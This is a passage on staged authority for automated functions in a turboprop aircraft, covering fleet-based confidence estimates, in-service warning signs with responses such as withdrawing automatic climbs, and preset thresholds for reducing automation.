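A fleet of 200 aircraft that each make 1,500 flights a year will complete 300,000 flights in the first year. If the computer would not have made any unnecessary climbs on those flights, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate of unnecessary climbs is below one in 100,000 flights. The manufacturer still learns little about regions the fleet avoided, and it can't tell from these flights how often pilots would refuse a necessary climb. It begins to learn how pilots respond in the second stage.

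Each stage can reveal a wrong assumption before many people depend on it, although none can confirm a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

### Signs that should reduce authority

Authority should be able to go down as well as up. EASA suggested that regulators ask how a manufacturer will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. For the turboprop, the signs might include these:

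| Sign | Possible meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor rejects satellite data much more often than assumed | Interference has spread | Allow only terrain warnings in that region |
| Pilots often cancel automatic climbs | Too many climbs are unnecessary | Return to recording or warnings |
| Pilots accept nearly every recommended airport within seconds | They have stopped checking | Hide the ranking until the pilot has made a first choice |
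| Touchdowns spread farther from the centreline | Guidance or its calibration is getting worse | Suspend landings in fog |
| Pilots repeatedly correct an error that the analysis left out | The severity rating rests on an unknown human fallback | Go back one stage and redo the rating |

The third sign is an unusual pattern in how human operators accept advice, which Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for. It is easy to mistake for success, because a high acceptance rate may only mean that the advice is good. The aircraft operator should therefore also include some poor recommendations in simulator sessions and count how many the pilots catch.

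The designer should set the thresholds before the aircraft enters service. Suppose the analysis allows one unnecessary climb in 100,000 flights, and two occur in the first 10,000. If the analysis were right, the chance of seeing two or more that soon would be about 0.5%. That is low enough to justify withdrawing the automatic climb while engineers investigate, even though neither flight came to harm. Restoring it should require the same evidence as the original release.

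Reducing a function's authority makes a flight safer only when someone else can do the work. If the turboprop's monitor starts missing bad data, giving its job to the pilot would increase the danger, because the pilot would have six seconds to do it while also watching the landing. The operator should stop satellite-guided landings in fog until the monitor works again.
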